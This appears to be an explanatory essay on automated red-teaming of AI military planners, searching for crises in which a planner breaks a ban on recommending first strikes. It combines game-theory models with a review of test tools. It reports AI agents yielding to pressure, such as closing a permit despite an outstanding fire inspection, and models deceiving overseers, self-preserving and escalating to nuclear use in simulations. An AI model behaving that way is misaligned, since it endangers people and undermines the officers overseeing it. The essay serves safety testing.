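# Automated search for crisis scenarios in which an AI war planner breaks a ban on striking first

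## What a ban on striking first is, and when a planner gains by breaking it

A ban on striking first forbids an AI system for military planning (the planner) from recommending an armed attack on a state that has not yet attacked. The planner reads a description of a crisis and proposes or ranks alternative plans, which the military calls courses of action. The ban covers both nuclear and conventional attacks unless its author says otherwise.

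People who want to know whether a planner obeys such a ban can write a few crises by hand and read its answers, or they can have a program do this. The attacking program, often itself a language model, changes one feature of the crisis after another (how soon a threat matures, how fast a rival grows, what the planner's country has promised its allies, how the briefing is worded) and keeps the versions in which the planner breaks the ban by recommending a first strike. As of late October 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole procedure against a first-strike ban. Researchers have tested language models in war games, and others have automated the search for failures in various kinds of AI systems. An older literature in economics and political science explains why a state might want to attack first. Any estimate of the procedure's value therefore rests partly on inference from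 this related work.

### Three forms of the ban

The simplest form of the ban is an instruction forbidding first strikes, which the developer adds to the text the planner reads before each task. The planner reads this instruction along with the rest of its input, including the description of the crisis and perhaps an order to protect an ally no matter what. A model may have learned to give the instruction a great deal of weight, but nothing in the mechanism forces the output to comply.

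The ban can also be a trained disposition. During training, the developer rewards the model for proposing options that hold fire and penalises it for proposing options that attack first, until it seldom proposes a first strike. The model then tends to hold fire without a reminder. But the training covered only a particular set of crises, and the developer still has to find out how the model behaves in a crisis unlike any of them.

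In the last form, the developer removes the option to strike first. The software around the planner offers a fixed menu of actions with no first strike on it, or a filter deletes any first strike from the planner's output before an officer sees it. The planner may still favour attacking, but no first strike reaches the officer unless the menu includes one, or the filter misses one, under another name.

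If the ban is an instruction or a trained disposition, a search for breaks finds crises that lead the planner to recommend striking first. The search can only find gaps in the menu or the filter if the ban works by removing that option.

### What military planning tools do now

Tools of roughly this kind are already in service, mostly to draft options. The United States Department of Defense unveiled a programme called Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the programme connects military users to AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence), which analyse operational data and recommend courses of action under human supervision. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners. *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) adds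 that the agents continuously scan intelligence systems and turn what they find into structured options within seconds, while people keep authority over targeting.

General-purpose language models are also in use at the same headquarters. The department runs a portal for its workforce called GenAI.mil, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 31 August that xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini there. The military edition of ChatGPT is used for document-heavy planning and logistics work, according to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks. Under a separate project, Thunderforge, the Pacific and European commands use planning agents from Scale AI. Scale AI claims 36% faster planning, but the only source for that figure is its own sponsored page, *Test More Courses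 of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

Richards and Arrington report the results of a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, the most detailed public account of an AI system building courses of action. The system took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its solutions were rated viable, meaning roughly that the plan could work given fuel, forces and similar limits. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their solutions were rated viable. The comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the vendor had cleaned and normalised the data beforehand. One of the operators called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. A high viability score is also little evidence of restraint, because a first strike can be feasible in terms of fuel and aircraft.

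None of these systems has the authority to start a war. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran language models through simulated nuclear crises, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussion, and that he expects them to do so more. The limits on AI authority are not permanent in every part of the forces. In cyber operations, for comparison, MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the head of Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that a human stays in the loop for all of his agents' work, but that the command widens their autonomy step by step as they prove themselves.

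For now, a planner that breaks the ban is giving bad advice, and how much harm that does depends on the officer who receives it. Richards and Arrington worry that an officer reviewing a polished recommendation at machine speed has a harder job than one who built the plan from scratch. They cite work from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology on how little protection a human in the loop gives when the interface encourages the user to defer. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports a similar complaint about targeting from a hearing in Washington in September, and Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes lasting concerns about who governs the agents. Official commitments to human control cover who decides, but not what the planner may propose. It is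 unclear from public reporting whether any fielded tool has a rule against recommending first strikes.

### Why the first blow can look best

In some crises, a planner that calculates competently will recommend attacking first, given the attacker's aims and the facts as the attacker sees them. Testing the ban therefore involves more than catching bugs.

In its plain form, a ban on striking first forbids both kinds of first strike that the literature distinguishes. A preemptive strike answers an attack that the striker believes is imminent. A preventive strike answers a danger expected later, usually because the rival is growing stronger. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) note in *Preventive Wars* that the philosopher Michael Walzer could defend preemptive strikes as self-defence but not preventive ones, since a capability to attack does not imply an intention to do so. How near the attack is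 also matters in the law on anticipatory self-defence.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of preemption in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), which later became a chapter of his best-known book. In his example, a householder goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to. The householder sees this and so has a reason to shoot first, which the burglar can also see. Schelling asked whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to fight even if their initial temptation to strike first was too small to cause a fight by itself.

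For calculating players, mutual fear of a surprise attack mostly does not escalate. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives each side a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, 0 if both attack at once, and −0.5 for suffering a surprise attack. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or error or because its real preferences differ from the assumed ones. If that chance is 0.2 for both, holding back has an expected payoff of 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and knowing that the other is worried changes nothing. If it is 0.8 for both, holding back has an expected payoff of 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point in this example is 0.5. The outcome is "either joint attack or no attack", with no gradual build-up of fear on either side of that point.

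If a planner reasons like this calculating player, its recommendations will switch abruptly to attack when the danger reaches a threshold, rather than shifting gradually as the danger rises. A search that samples only crises below that threshold will give no warning of the switch.

Schelling then shows how the spiral can return. Suppose each side relies on a warning system that can miss an attack by mistaking a plane for a seagull, or raise a false alarm by mistaking a seagull for a plane. For a given budget, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. When the danger of attack rises, a sensible commander accepts more false alarms to miss fewer real attacks, which makes him more likely to attack by mistake. The other side sees this and adjusts its own system in the same direction, which prompts the first side to adjust again. Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down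 or keeps escalating.

The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 1989 that the spiral does not occur between rational adversaries, according to a footnote in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Schelling's own first model partly supports this view. The warning-system version seems harder to dismiss because it involves instruments that make errors, and a planner that relies on sensors and intelligence feeds has the same problem.

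James Fearon's 1995 article addresses the more basic question of why two sides sometimes fight instead of reaching a deal. War destroys things, so there should always be some division of what is at stake that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they fail to agree on it is private information, since each side knows its own strength and resolve and has reasons to misrepresent them. The other is a commitment problem. Both sides may find the same deal acceptable but not trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority can enforce promises between states.

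Preemptive war is one result of a commitment problem. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can credibly promise not to. Fearon shows that no peaceful settlement can sustain itself when attacking instead of defending raises the chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. He doubts that this condition explains much history. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the advantage of going first, he finds nobody reasoning that war had to come whatever the diplomats agreed. He finds it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable deals, which makes other causes more likely to lead to war.

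He thinks preventive motives matter more. Take a declining state and a rising rival, and let the rival's chance of winning a war grow from r₁ today to r₂ tomorrow, where it stays. Tomorrow the rival will demand everything that its new strength can extract, and it cannot bind itself today to demand less. The best it can do is give way completely for one period. The declining state therefore prefers to fight now whenever

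δr₂ − r₁ > C(1 − δ)²

where C is the declining state's cost of war and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much it values the next period relative to this one.

For example, if each period's stake is worth 1 and δ is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 today and 0.4 tomorrow, and war reduces its payoff by 2. Fighting now is therefore worth 7 − 2 = 5. If it waits, it gets at most the full 1 today, and from tomorrow the rival leaves it 0.2 a period, just enough that it gains nothing by fighting. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so it attacks now. A permanent split giving it 0.55 a period would be worth 5.5 to it and 4.5 to the rival, which can expect only 1 from war if war also reduces its payoff by 2. Both states would prefer this split to war, but the rival has no reason to keep to it after the first period.

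In this argument, neither state is malicious, and the two agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger", as Fearon puts it, rather than a later attack. A briefing for an AI planner could therefore contain no sign of hostile intent and still describe a crisis in which a first strike has the higher expected value. Fearon doubts that the preventive logic by itself produced the war of 1914, though it made Berlin much more willing to run the risk. He adds that the rising state could, in principle, avoid an attack by handing over some of the sources of its new strength.

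Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains preemption and prevention with one condition. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus that peace would save. If war destroys a fraction d of the stakes and the states are patient, a declining state attacks once its loss in the chance of victory, times (1 − d), exceeds d. With a fifth of the stakes destroyed, the threshold is a drop of 25 percentage points. The same condition applies to preemption because a state that chooses to talk today hands the first-strike advantage to the other side. The shift in power then comes from the decision to wait, whereas in prevention it comes from economic or military growth. For scenario design, this means that an approaching deadline and a growing rival both act through the shift in power in Powell's model, even if they look like separate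 worries in a briefing.

Abbink and colleagues tested whether people behave this way by turning the preventive case into a laboratory game, whose three main versions were played by 230 students in Nanjing. Two players share 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer, and the declining player either accepts it or fights for the whole 20 tokens, which costs each side 5. The declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting at once is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, while the rising player can offer no more than 10 in the first stage, so in theory the declining player always fights.

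In practice declining players fought in the first stage 56.6 per cent of the time. In a second version their early chance of winning was 0.7, which lowers the value of fighting to 9, so a large enough offer should prevent war. They still fought in 41.0 per cent of rounds. In a third version the rising player could make a binding promise about the second stage, and war occurred in 44.3 per cent. Non-binding promises had no detectable effect. The incentives moved behaviour in the predicted direction, but only by 12 to 16 points, whereas the theory predicts a jump from always fighting to never fighting. Some players declined a fight that paid slightly better on average, perhaps because they disliked the risk, and many others fought despite receiving a sufficient offer. The players were students playing for about ten dollars, who saw neutral labels like "Person A", so military planners may behave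 differently. Still, the result is a reason not to expect any decision-maker, human or machine, to follow the formula exactly, and not to assume that humans never strike first in crises that give them no good reason to.

### A toy planner

A small model shows what all this does to a ban. Imagine a planner that compares two options and recommends the one with the higher value. Striking now is worth

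p₀ − c − k

and waiting is worth

(1 − q)s + q(p₁ − c − a).

Here p₀ is the chance of winning a war that starts now, p₁ the chance of winning one that starts later, and c the cost of war. The chance that war comes anyway if the planner's side waits is q, and s is the value of peace. The loss from failing an ally, a, falls due if war comes after a delay. The last symbol, k, is the penalty that stands for the ban: the amount by which training or instruction marks down the option of striking first. Setting the first expression against the second and solving for q, the planner strikes when q exceeds

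(s − p₀ + c + k) / (s − p₁ + c + a)

provided the bottom line is positive.

With p₀ = 0.7, c = 0.2, s = 0.6, a = 0 and no ban (k = 0), striking is worth 0.5. If waiting would reduce the chance of victory to p₁ = 0.4, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.4q, and the planner strikes when q exceeds 0.25. A ban with k = 0.3 lowers the value of striking to 0.2. At p₁ = 0.4, waiting is worth at least that much even if war is certain, so the planner never strikes. If the rival grows faster, so that p₁ falls to 0.1, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.7q, and the planner strikes despite the ban when q exceeds about 0.57.

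The table gives the chance of later war above which the planner strikes, for several values of p₁ and three strengths of the ban.

| Chance of winning later (p₁) | No ban (k = 0) | k = 0.3 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | never strikes | never strikes |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.80 | never strikes |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | never strikes |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.57 | never strikes |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

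Doubling the penalty confines the failures to rarer crises but does not eliminate them. Changing other parameters can also make the planner break the ban. If p₁ stays at 0.4, where the ban with k = 0.3 looked safe, but a is 0.3 because an ally will suffer from the delay, the threshold for q drops to 0.57 again, as if the military balance had collapsed. The value of peace, s, may also be lower because of the terms a stronger rival will impose, which is Fearon's worry. Once s falls below 0.2, the planner strikes even when q is zero and nobody expects a later war. Preemptive crises occur where q is close to 1 and p₁ is low because the enemy would land the first blow. Preventive crises occur across a much larger range of parameter values.

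For the penalty to hold everywhere, k must be larger than p₀ − c − s, which covers certain peace, and at least p₀ − p₁ + a, which covers certain war. Since probabilities stay between 0 and 1, a penalty just above 1 plus the largest possible a is enough, as long as the value of peace is never negative. This is an easy repair in the toy model, but it depends on a ceiling for a, and a scenario can put an ally's whole population at stake. Removing the option avoids the problem by deleting the first expression, which amounts to making k infinite.

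Developers can't set k directly in a real planner. A language model does not compute this formula, and its recommendations may also change with the wording of a crisis even when every number stays the same. Developers also can't read k from inside a trained model, so they have to rely on a record of crises and recommendations. Suppose that record covers every value of q from 0 to 1, but always with p₁ at 0.4 and no ally in danger. A planner with k = 0.3 passes every test, and so does a planner with an infinite k. Developers can tell the two apart only by writing a crisis in which waiting does more harm than in any of these.

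## The case for searching automatically, and how the search works

A developer who writes a dozen crises by hand and sees the planner obey the ban in all of them knows only that the ban works in those dozen. Supporters of automatic search worry about the combinations that nobody wrote. The planner may obey the ban when it faces a short deadline, a fast-growing rival or a promise to an ally alone, but still recommend an attack when it faces all three. If nobody tests that combination, an officer may be the first to encounter it, in a real emergency, with a finished plan for a first strike on the screen and little time to challenge it. If a program finds it first, the failure happens in a test and uses only some computing time.

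A program is better suited to this search because there are too many possible crises for people to write and read by hand. If eight features of a crisis matter and each can take five values, there are 390,625 combinations, and a team that wrote and read ten a day would need more than a century to get through them. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) face the same difficulty with robots and other autonomous systems. They point out that an obstacle in one spot may be a hazard only if other obstacles stand in particular spots, and they consider it infeasible to write a comprehensive set of rare scenarios by hand.

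People also tend to write the crises they already have in mind. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a wargame report hosted by George Mason University, describes the usual practice of having analysts play the enemy as expensive, hard to scale and limited by the analysts' availability and biases. In the exercise it reports, an off-the-shelf AI system instead played Russia against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. NSI found that the system applied coherent and realistic pressure, including economic coercion and deniable operations, but modelled leaders' psychology and the friction inside institutions poorly. The game did not test a ban, but it suggests that a language model can write a rival's side of a crisis well enough to be useful.

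The best argument for searching is that the ban applies to every crisis, so a single genuine counterexample shows that the planner breaks it, even if the search has examined only a tiny part of what could happen. The developer can then read the planner's answer, see which facts came before the recommendation to attack, and retrain the planner or keep it away from that kind of crisis. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because the result depends on how much the search covered and how good it was at finding violations. ISO 21448, a safety standard that Hodge and colleagues use, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. In those terms, the search is meant to turn unknown unsafe crises into known ones.

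### The loop

The search starts by encoding a crisis as a list of parameters. These might include the number of weeks until a rival's new weapon is ready, the yearly growth of its forces, the reliability of the intelligence, and whether a treaty obliges the planner's country to defend a neighbour. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail: a description in words, a set of ranges for the parameters, and a concrete scenario that gives each parameter one value. The search moves among concrete scenarios within the ranges, so the choice of ranges limits what it can find. For example, if the time until the weapon is ready ranges from one month to a year, the search will never try six hours.

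The planner reads prose, so the program next has to write the settings up as a briefing. It can insert the values into fixed sentences, which guarantees that nothing else changes from one version to the next. It can also have a language model write the briefing, which will look more realistic, but the model may add unrequested facts. If it adds that the rival has already opened fire, an attack is no longer a first strike and the test is void. Checking the text before the planner reads it can catch such errors. In the York system, a second, independent language model criticises each scenario so that the first can refine it.

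The program then runs the planner on the same briefing several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one briefing can produce different recommendations. If the planner recommends a strike in one run out of five on average, a single run will miss the problem 80 per cent of the time, and five runs will still miss it about a third of the time. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used *Bloom*, an automated testing tool from the AI developer Anthropic, to run each of 50 scenarios five times and score how strongly the model showed the behaviour under test. Scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave nearly the same result every time, but those with middling averages varied a lot because small differences in the conversation could raise or lower the score. If war planners behave similarly, crises in which the planner could either keep or break the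 ban need the most runs.

After each run, the judge decides whether the planner recommended a banned first strike and scores how close it came to doing so, for example on a scale from 0 to 10. An answer that rejects striking might get 0, one that lists a strike as a serious option 4, one that ranks it second 7, and one that recommends it 10. The program uses these scores to pick the most promising crises, changes them, and runs the planner again, repeating this until the time or money runs out.

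In symbols, the search looks for

x* = arg max Pr[J(π(x)) = 1], over all x in X

where X is the set of permitted crises, π(x) is the planner's answer to crisis x, and J is 1 if the judge finds a break and 0 otherwise. The formula picks the crisis with the highest chance of a break. Nobody can observe that chance directly, so the program estimates it by the share of runs that break the ban. Early on, this share is usually zero everywhere, and the program has to maximise the average near-miss score in its place. A poor score can then mislead the search. If the judge gives points for belligerent language, the program will collect angry briefings and angry replies that never recommend an attack.

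A developer also wants to find more than the single worst crisis, because five unrelated breaks of the ban offer more to learn from than a hundred slight variations on one. Most searches therefore divide their effort between varying the crises that scored well, which computer scientists call exploitation, and trying new ones, which they call exploration. The York system chooses between the two after each round of simulation, based on how the last scenarios scored.

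### A break that needs two changes

The toy planner from the previous section shows why it matters to change several parameters together. In this example, the ban has k = 0.3, the chance of later war, q, is fixed at 0.5, and the other values are unchanged. The developer starts from a crisis in which no ally is in danger and the planner's side would win a later war with probability p₁ = 0.4. The developer can lower p₁ as far as 0.1 and raise the loss from failing an ally, a, as far as 0.2.

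| Crisis | p₁ | a | Striking minus waiting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0 | −0.20 | wait |
| Faster rival growth | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | wait |
| Ally in danger | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.10 | wait |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.2 | +0.05 | strike |

A developer who changes one parameter at a time, resetting it before changing the other, will test only the first three crises, and the planner passes all of them. The planner breaks the ban when both parameters change. With these numbers, the value of striking minus the value of waiting is (a − p₁)/2, so the planner strikes whenever the loss from failing the ally (a) is larger than the chance of winning later (p₁). The result depends on the ranges as well as the method, because single changes would also have found a break if the developer had allowed values of a above 0.4.

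A search that follows the margin in the fourth column finds the break easily. From the starting point, each 0.1 reduction in p₁ or 0.1 increase in a raises the margin by 0.05, which brings the planner closer to striking. Five such steps take it from −0.20 to +0.05. If the judge reported only "break" or "no break", the first four steps would all return "no break", and the program would have no evidence that it was moving in the right direction. The loop therefore needs a near-miss score. A real planner doesn't report its margin, so the judge has to estimate one from the text of the recommendation.

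### Searching by numbers

Numerical search treats a crisis as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. It usually starts with points spread across the whole space, often chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. To choose 20 crises, the program divides each parameter's range into 20 slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different parameters at random. Each slice is therefore tested exactly once, whereas plain random sampling can leave parts of a range untested. *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2021) used this method to set up 3,729 simulated encounters between two pairs of aircraft. Each encounter lasted 12 minutes, and the batch took about ten days to run at three times normal speed.

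The method spreads values evenly over each parameter but leaves the combinations to chance. In the toy example, if p₁ ranges from 0.1 to 0.4 and a from 0 to 0.2, the planner breaks the ban in one corner that makes up a twelfth of the space. A sample of 20 crises would contain between one and two breaks on average, but could contain none.

Once the planner has answered the sampled crises, the developer can work out which parameters mattered most. A Sobol index measures how much of the variation in the results comes from one parameter on its own:

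Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and Xᵢ is the parameter. To calculate the index for rival growth, the developer fixes growth at one value, averages the result over all the other parameters, and repeats this for other values of growth. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the total variance of the result. If the parameters vary independently, any variance not explained by the single-parameter indices comes from parameters acting in combination.

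How much p₁ and a each seem to matter depends heavily on which result the developer measures. If the developer measures the toy planner's margin, p₁ accounts for 69 per cent of the variance and a for 31 per cent. Their combination adds nothing, because the margin is just a difference between the two. If the developer records only whether the planner broke the ban, p₁ accounts for about 27 per cent, a for 15 per cent, and their combination for the remaining 58 per cent. A developer who took the 15 per cent to mean that allies hardly mattered, and so left a at zero, would find no more breaks.

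*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* (2025), a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School in California, applies this whole sequence to military AI. Atlatl is a wargame by Chris Darken of the same school, in which two sides move infantry, armour and artillery across a hexagonal grid. According to *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025), even one of its small scenarios has about a billion states, too many to examine one by one.

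The thesis tested three AI players on a small scenario. Two followed scripts written by people, and the third, called Pascal, was a neural network trained on the same scenario. Latin hypercube sampling produced 20,000 variations of the scenario. The score for each compared a match of Blue against Red with a match of Red against Red, presumably so that a side's built-in disadvantage would not count as bad play. Sobol indices then identified the influential parameters.

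The last stage was a neighbourhood search, which starts from a scenario, tries small changes to it, and moves to a changed version if the AI player does worse there. It reduced the player's performance by up to 65 per cent. It was more efficient than differential evolution and lowered performance further. Differential evolution is a standard method that keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones from the differences between them.

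The players had different weaknesses. The scripted ones did worst when the forces were unequal or the opponent changed. The neural network was more sensitive to the length of the scenario and to unfamiliar groups of terrain. If war planners differ as much, the crises that lead one planner to break the ban may be a poor guide to when the next will break it, and developers would have to repeat the search for every new version. Changes to terrain near the centre of the map had consistent effects, which suggests that some weaknesses form patterns a developer can describe, and so perhaps repair.

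*Adversarial Experimentation in Atlatl* is the closest military precedent for the numerical part of the loop. The thesis shows that sampling followed by local search can find weaknesses in military AI players within a fixed game. However, a failure in Atlatl means playing the game badly, while a planner that breaks its ban may be playing well, as the toy planner does. Atlatl also produces a numerical score automatically, whereas someone testing a ban has to build a judge first. The thesis leaves open whether a score derived from a written recommendation would be smooth enough for the same method to work.

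Local search can also spend too much effort on the problems it starts with. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* describes a similar problem in training. A program learned to play Atlatl while exploring mainly how to protect itself against 16 known opponents, yet some of those opponents still held the red side below the result the program had calculated. The paper attributes this partly to the lack of more general exploration.

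### False reports in place of new crises

A search can also change what the planner believes about the crisis without changing the crisis itself. *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment* (Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation MITRE, uses a game called CyberStrike. An AI agent controls four hackers who try to reach a target computer behind layers of defending computers. At first the agent doesn't know which computer defends which. If a hacker attacks a computer that still has a defender, the agent loses that hacker for the rest of the game.

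The researchers recorded 10,000 of the trained agents' decisions. They falsified one item in what the agent saw at one moment, without changing the actual network. They dropped the cases where the agent still made the same move. In the rest, they played the game to the end and compared the outcome with that of the undisturbed game. They averaged these comparisons to rank the items by how much damage a false value did.

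For one agent, the most damaging item to falsify was whether a particular computer was defending another, and eight of the ten most damaging items concerned the structure of the network. Falsifying the top item in the first two steps tended to help the agent, but doing so at steps 10 and 15 hurt it most. The agent also seemed easier to mislead in kinds of situations it had seldom met in training.

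For a war planner, the same procedure would rank the reports in a briefing by how readily a mistake in each one makes the planner change its advice from waiting to attacking. A false sign that the rival is preparing to launch, like Schelling's seagull, would be an obvious candidate for a high rank. A third state that wanted a war between the other two could also supply the false sign on purpose. The effect of timing suggests that a search should vary both the news and when it arrives in a crisis.

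Bissey and colleagues altered one item at one moment in each game, partly because testing chains of alterations would make the amount of computation grow exponentially. Their experiment would therefore have missed a failure like the toy planner's, which needs two changes. The agents in CyberStrike also had no rule they were forbidden to break.

### Letting a model write the crises

Numerical search needs its list of parameters in advance, and many things that might influence a planner's decision are hard to express as parameters, such as the tone of a briefing, the rank of the person who delivers bad news, or the history behind a promise to an ally. An attacker model, a language model that writes and revises scenarios to make the planner fail, can change all of these. It can also read the planner's reply. If the planner holds fire because talks are continuing, the attacker can write a version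 in which the talks have collapsed.

Military researchers already use AI agents to look for weaknesses in plans. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses 50 scenarios built from five templates, including maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation. In its most elaborate arrangement, five agents propose courses of action for the Blue side, others stress-test each proposal on behalf of Red, and an adjudicator revises the best two before choosing one. The doctrinal part of the evaluation covers criteria such as clear objectives, supply, risk and tempo, none of which directly penalises a plan for starting the war. To test a ban on striking first, a developer would need to change the scoring and have the agents look for weaknesses in the planner rather than the plan.

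Civilian researchers have built something closer to the loop. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that use software tools to carry out office and administrative tasks. They divided the ways such agents can fail into 16 types of risk. For each type, they specified how the failure comes about, what kind of pressure the attacker should apply and how the judge should decide. Human experts then wrote seven complete example scenarios, which a language model expanded into 100 candidates. An automatic filter removed poor candidates, limited how many shared a field or theme, and kept 60. With the seven originals, this made 67 scenarios for each type and 1,072 in total.

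In one scenario, the agent helps manage building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed every inspection, but in the underlying records a fire inspection is still outstanding. The attacker, posing as a user, mentions the approaching move-in date and asks the agent to keep things moving. The agent checks the records. The attacker then tells it not to turn the task into a full review, and the agent writes that it has found nothing to block the permit. On the third request, it closes the permit. A similar test for a war planner could combine a deadline, an intelligence summary that overstates the threat, and an annex that contains the correction.

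Jia and colleagues ran 12 models through every scenario twice, once with a message that the agent could work independently and once with a warning about forbidden actions. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1 per cent of the runs. Two Claude models stayed below 10 per cent, while Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 80 per cent. Because the scenarios were designed to produce failures, these figures don't estimate how often the agents would fail in ordinary work.

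Agents failed less often when the boundary was explicit, as with decisions they had no authority to make. A ban on striking first is meant to be explicit, so a planner may do better than the average. But agents failed most often, in 77.9 per cent of runs, when the context was misleading, and the warning helped relatively little with the group of risks that includes misleading context. A planner might therefore remember the ban but misread the crisis it applies to.

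Jia and colleagues automated only part of the search. The attacker adapts its messages during a conversation of up to four turns, but every model faces the same 1,072 scenarios, and the pipeline does not use a model's failures to write harder ones for it. This makes comparisons between models fairer but weakens the search for failures.

In Anthropic's tool Bloom, the tester describes a behaviour, and a model works out how that behaviour might show itself. The model then invents scenarios and plays them out with the model under test, acting as both the user and any software tools. Finally, a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and Gupta and colleagues report the share that score 7 or more. In a few days, they built tests for four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation, and ran them on 16 models. To test a ban on striking first, the tester would describe the behaviour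 as recommending a first strike.

The other tool, Petri, is better suited to exploration. Anthropic gives an auditor model a short instruction describing what to investigate, and the auditor runs the conversation with the model under test. It can invent tools, send messages and roll the conversation back to an earlier point. In a crisis exercise, the auditor could return to the moment before the planner chose to wait, then change the next piece of news, much as a neighbourhood search changes one parameter. In the first published trial, Anthropic applied 111 instructions to 14 models and found deception and attempts to undermine oversight, among other behaviour. Petri has since moved to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Meridian Labs' current documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 built-in starting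 instructions.

Gupta and colleagues suggest using Petri to discover examples of a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. The same order would make sense for testing a ban on striking first. Petri might find that a planner recommends attacking when an ally is about to fall, and Bloom could then generate a hundred crises of that kind to measure how often it does so. Neither tool searches for the crisis most likely to make the planner break the ban, so a developer would still have to add a step that keeps the most promising scenarios and revises them.

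The quality of the attacker limits what any such search can find. In one of Gupta and colleagues' experiments, several models each ran the same scenarios on a model instructed to grow increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 ran them, that model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary version. When the others did, the gap was about 6 points. A developer who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that there was hardly anything to find. Jia and colleagues used a single model, GPT-5.4, to expand the scenarios, play the attacker and serve as the main judge, though three other models checked its verdicts. Any blind spot in GPT-5.4 would probably affect both the scenarios and the attacks.

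Developers can measure this weakness by planting faults. Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed ten models to behave oddly and checked whether Bloom could tell them from ordinary models. It succeeded with all but the self-promoting model, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. Someone testing a first-strike ban could secretly instruct a planner to recommend an attack whenever, say, a rival's forces are about to double and an ally has asked for help. If the search can't find this planted combination, it gives little reassurance when it finds nothing in the real planner.

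The two families can also be combined, with a numerical method choosing the facts of a crisis and a language model writing them up and suggesting features that the list of parameters left out. Hodge and colleagues have built something similar for robots. Their system writes scenarios as structured data, runs them in a simulator, uses the measured results to decide what to try next, and then groups the failures by theme. They report that it finds more edge cases and hazards than baseline methods. The whole system runs on a laptop, which would matter for testing a military planner, since the briefings and the breaks would probably be secret and could not be sent to an attacker model on a company's servers. But models small enough for a laptop may be weaker attackers than the largest ones, which would make the ban look stronger than it is.

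## The case that simulated crises measure the game and not the planner

Whoever builds a simulated crisis chooses which options to offer the planner, what role to assign it and what counts as winning. Some specialists in war games suspect that such choices explain much of the escalation that researchers have reported in language models. If so, a search for crises in which the planner recommends attacking first may mostly find ways to build a game that ends in an attack, rather than flaws in the planner.

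The dispute centres on two studies. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne reported tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulated crises between two nuclear powers.

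### The Red and Blue game

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected to see the same thing when they ran their own game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a military crisis between Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long and bitter border dispute. AI players ran both sides, set their own agendas and described their moves freely. Over several turns they avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

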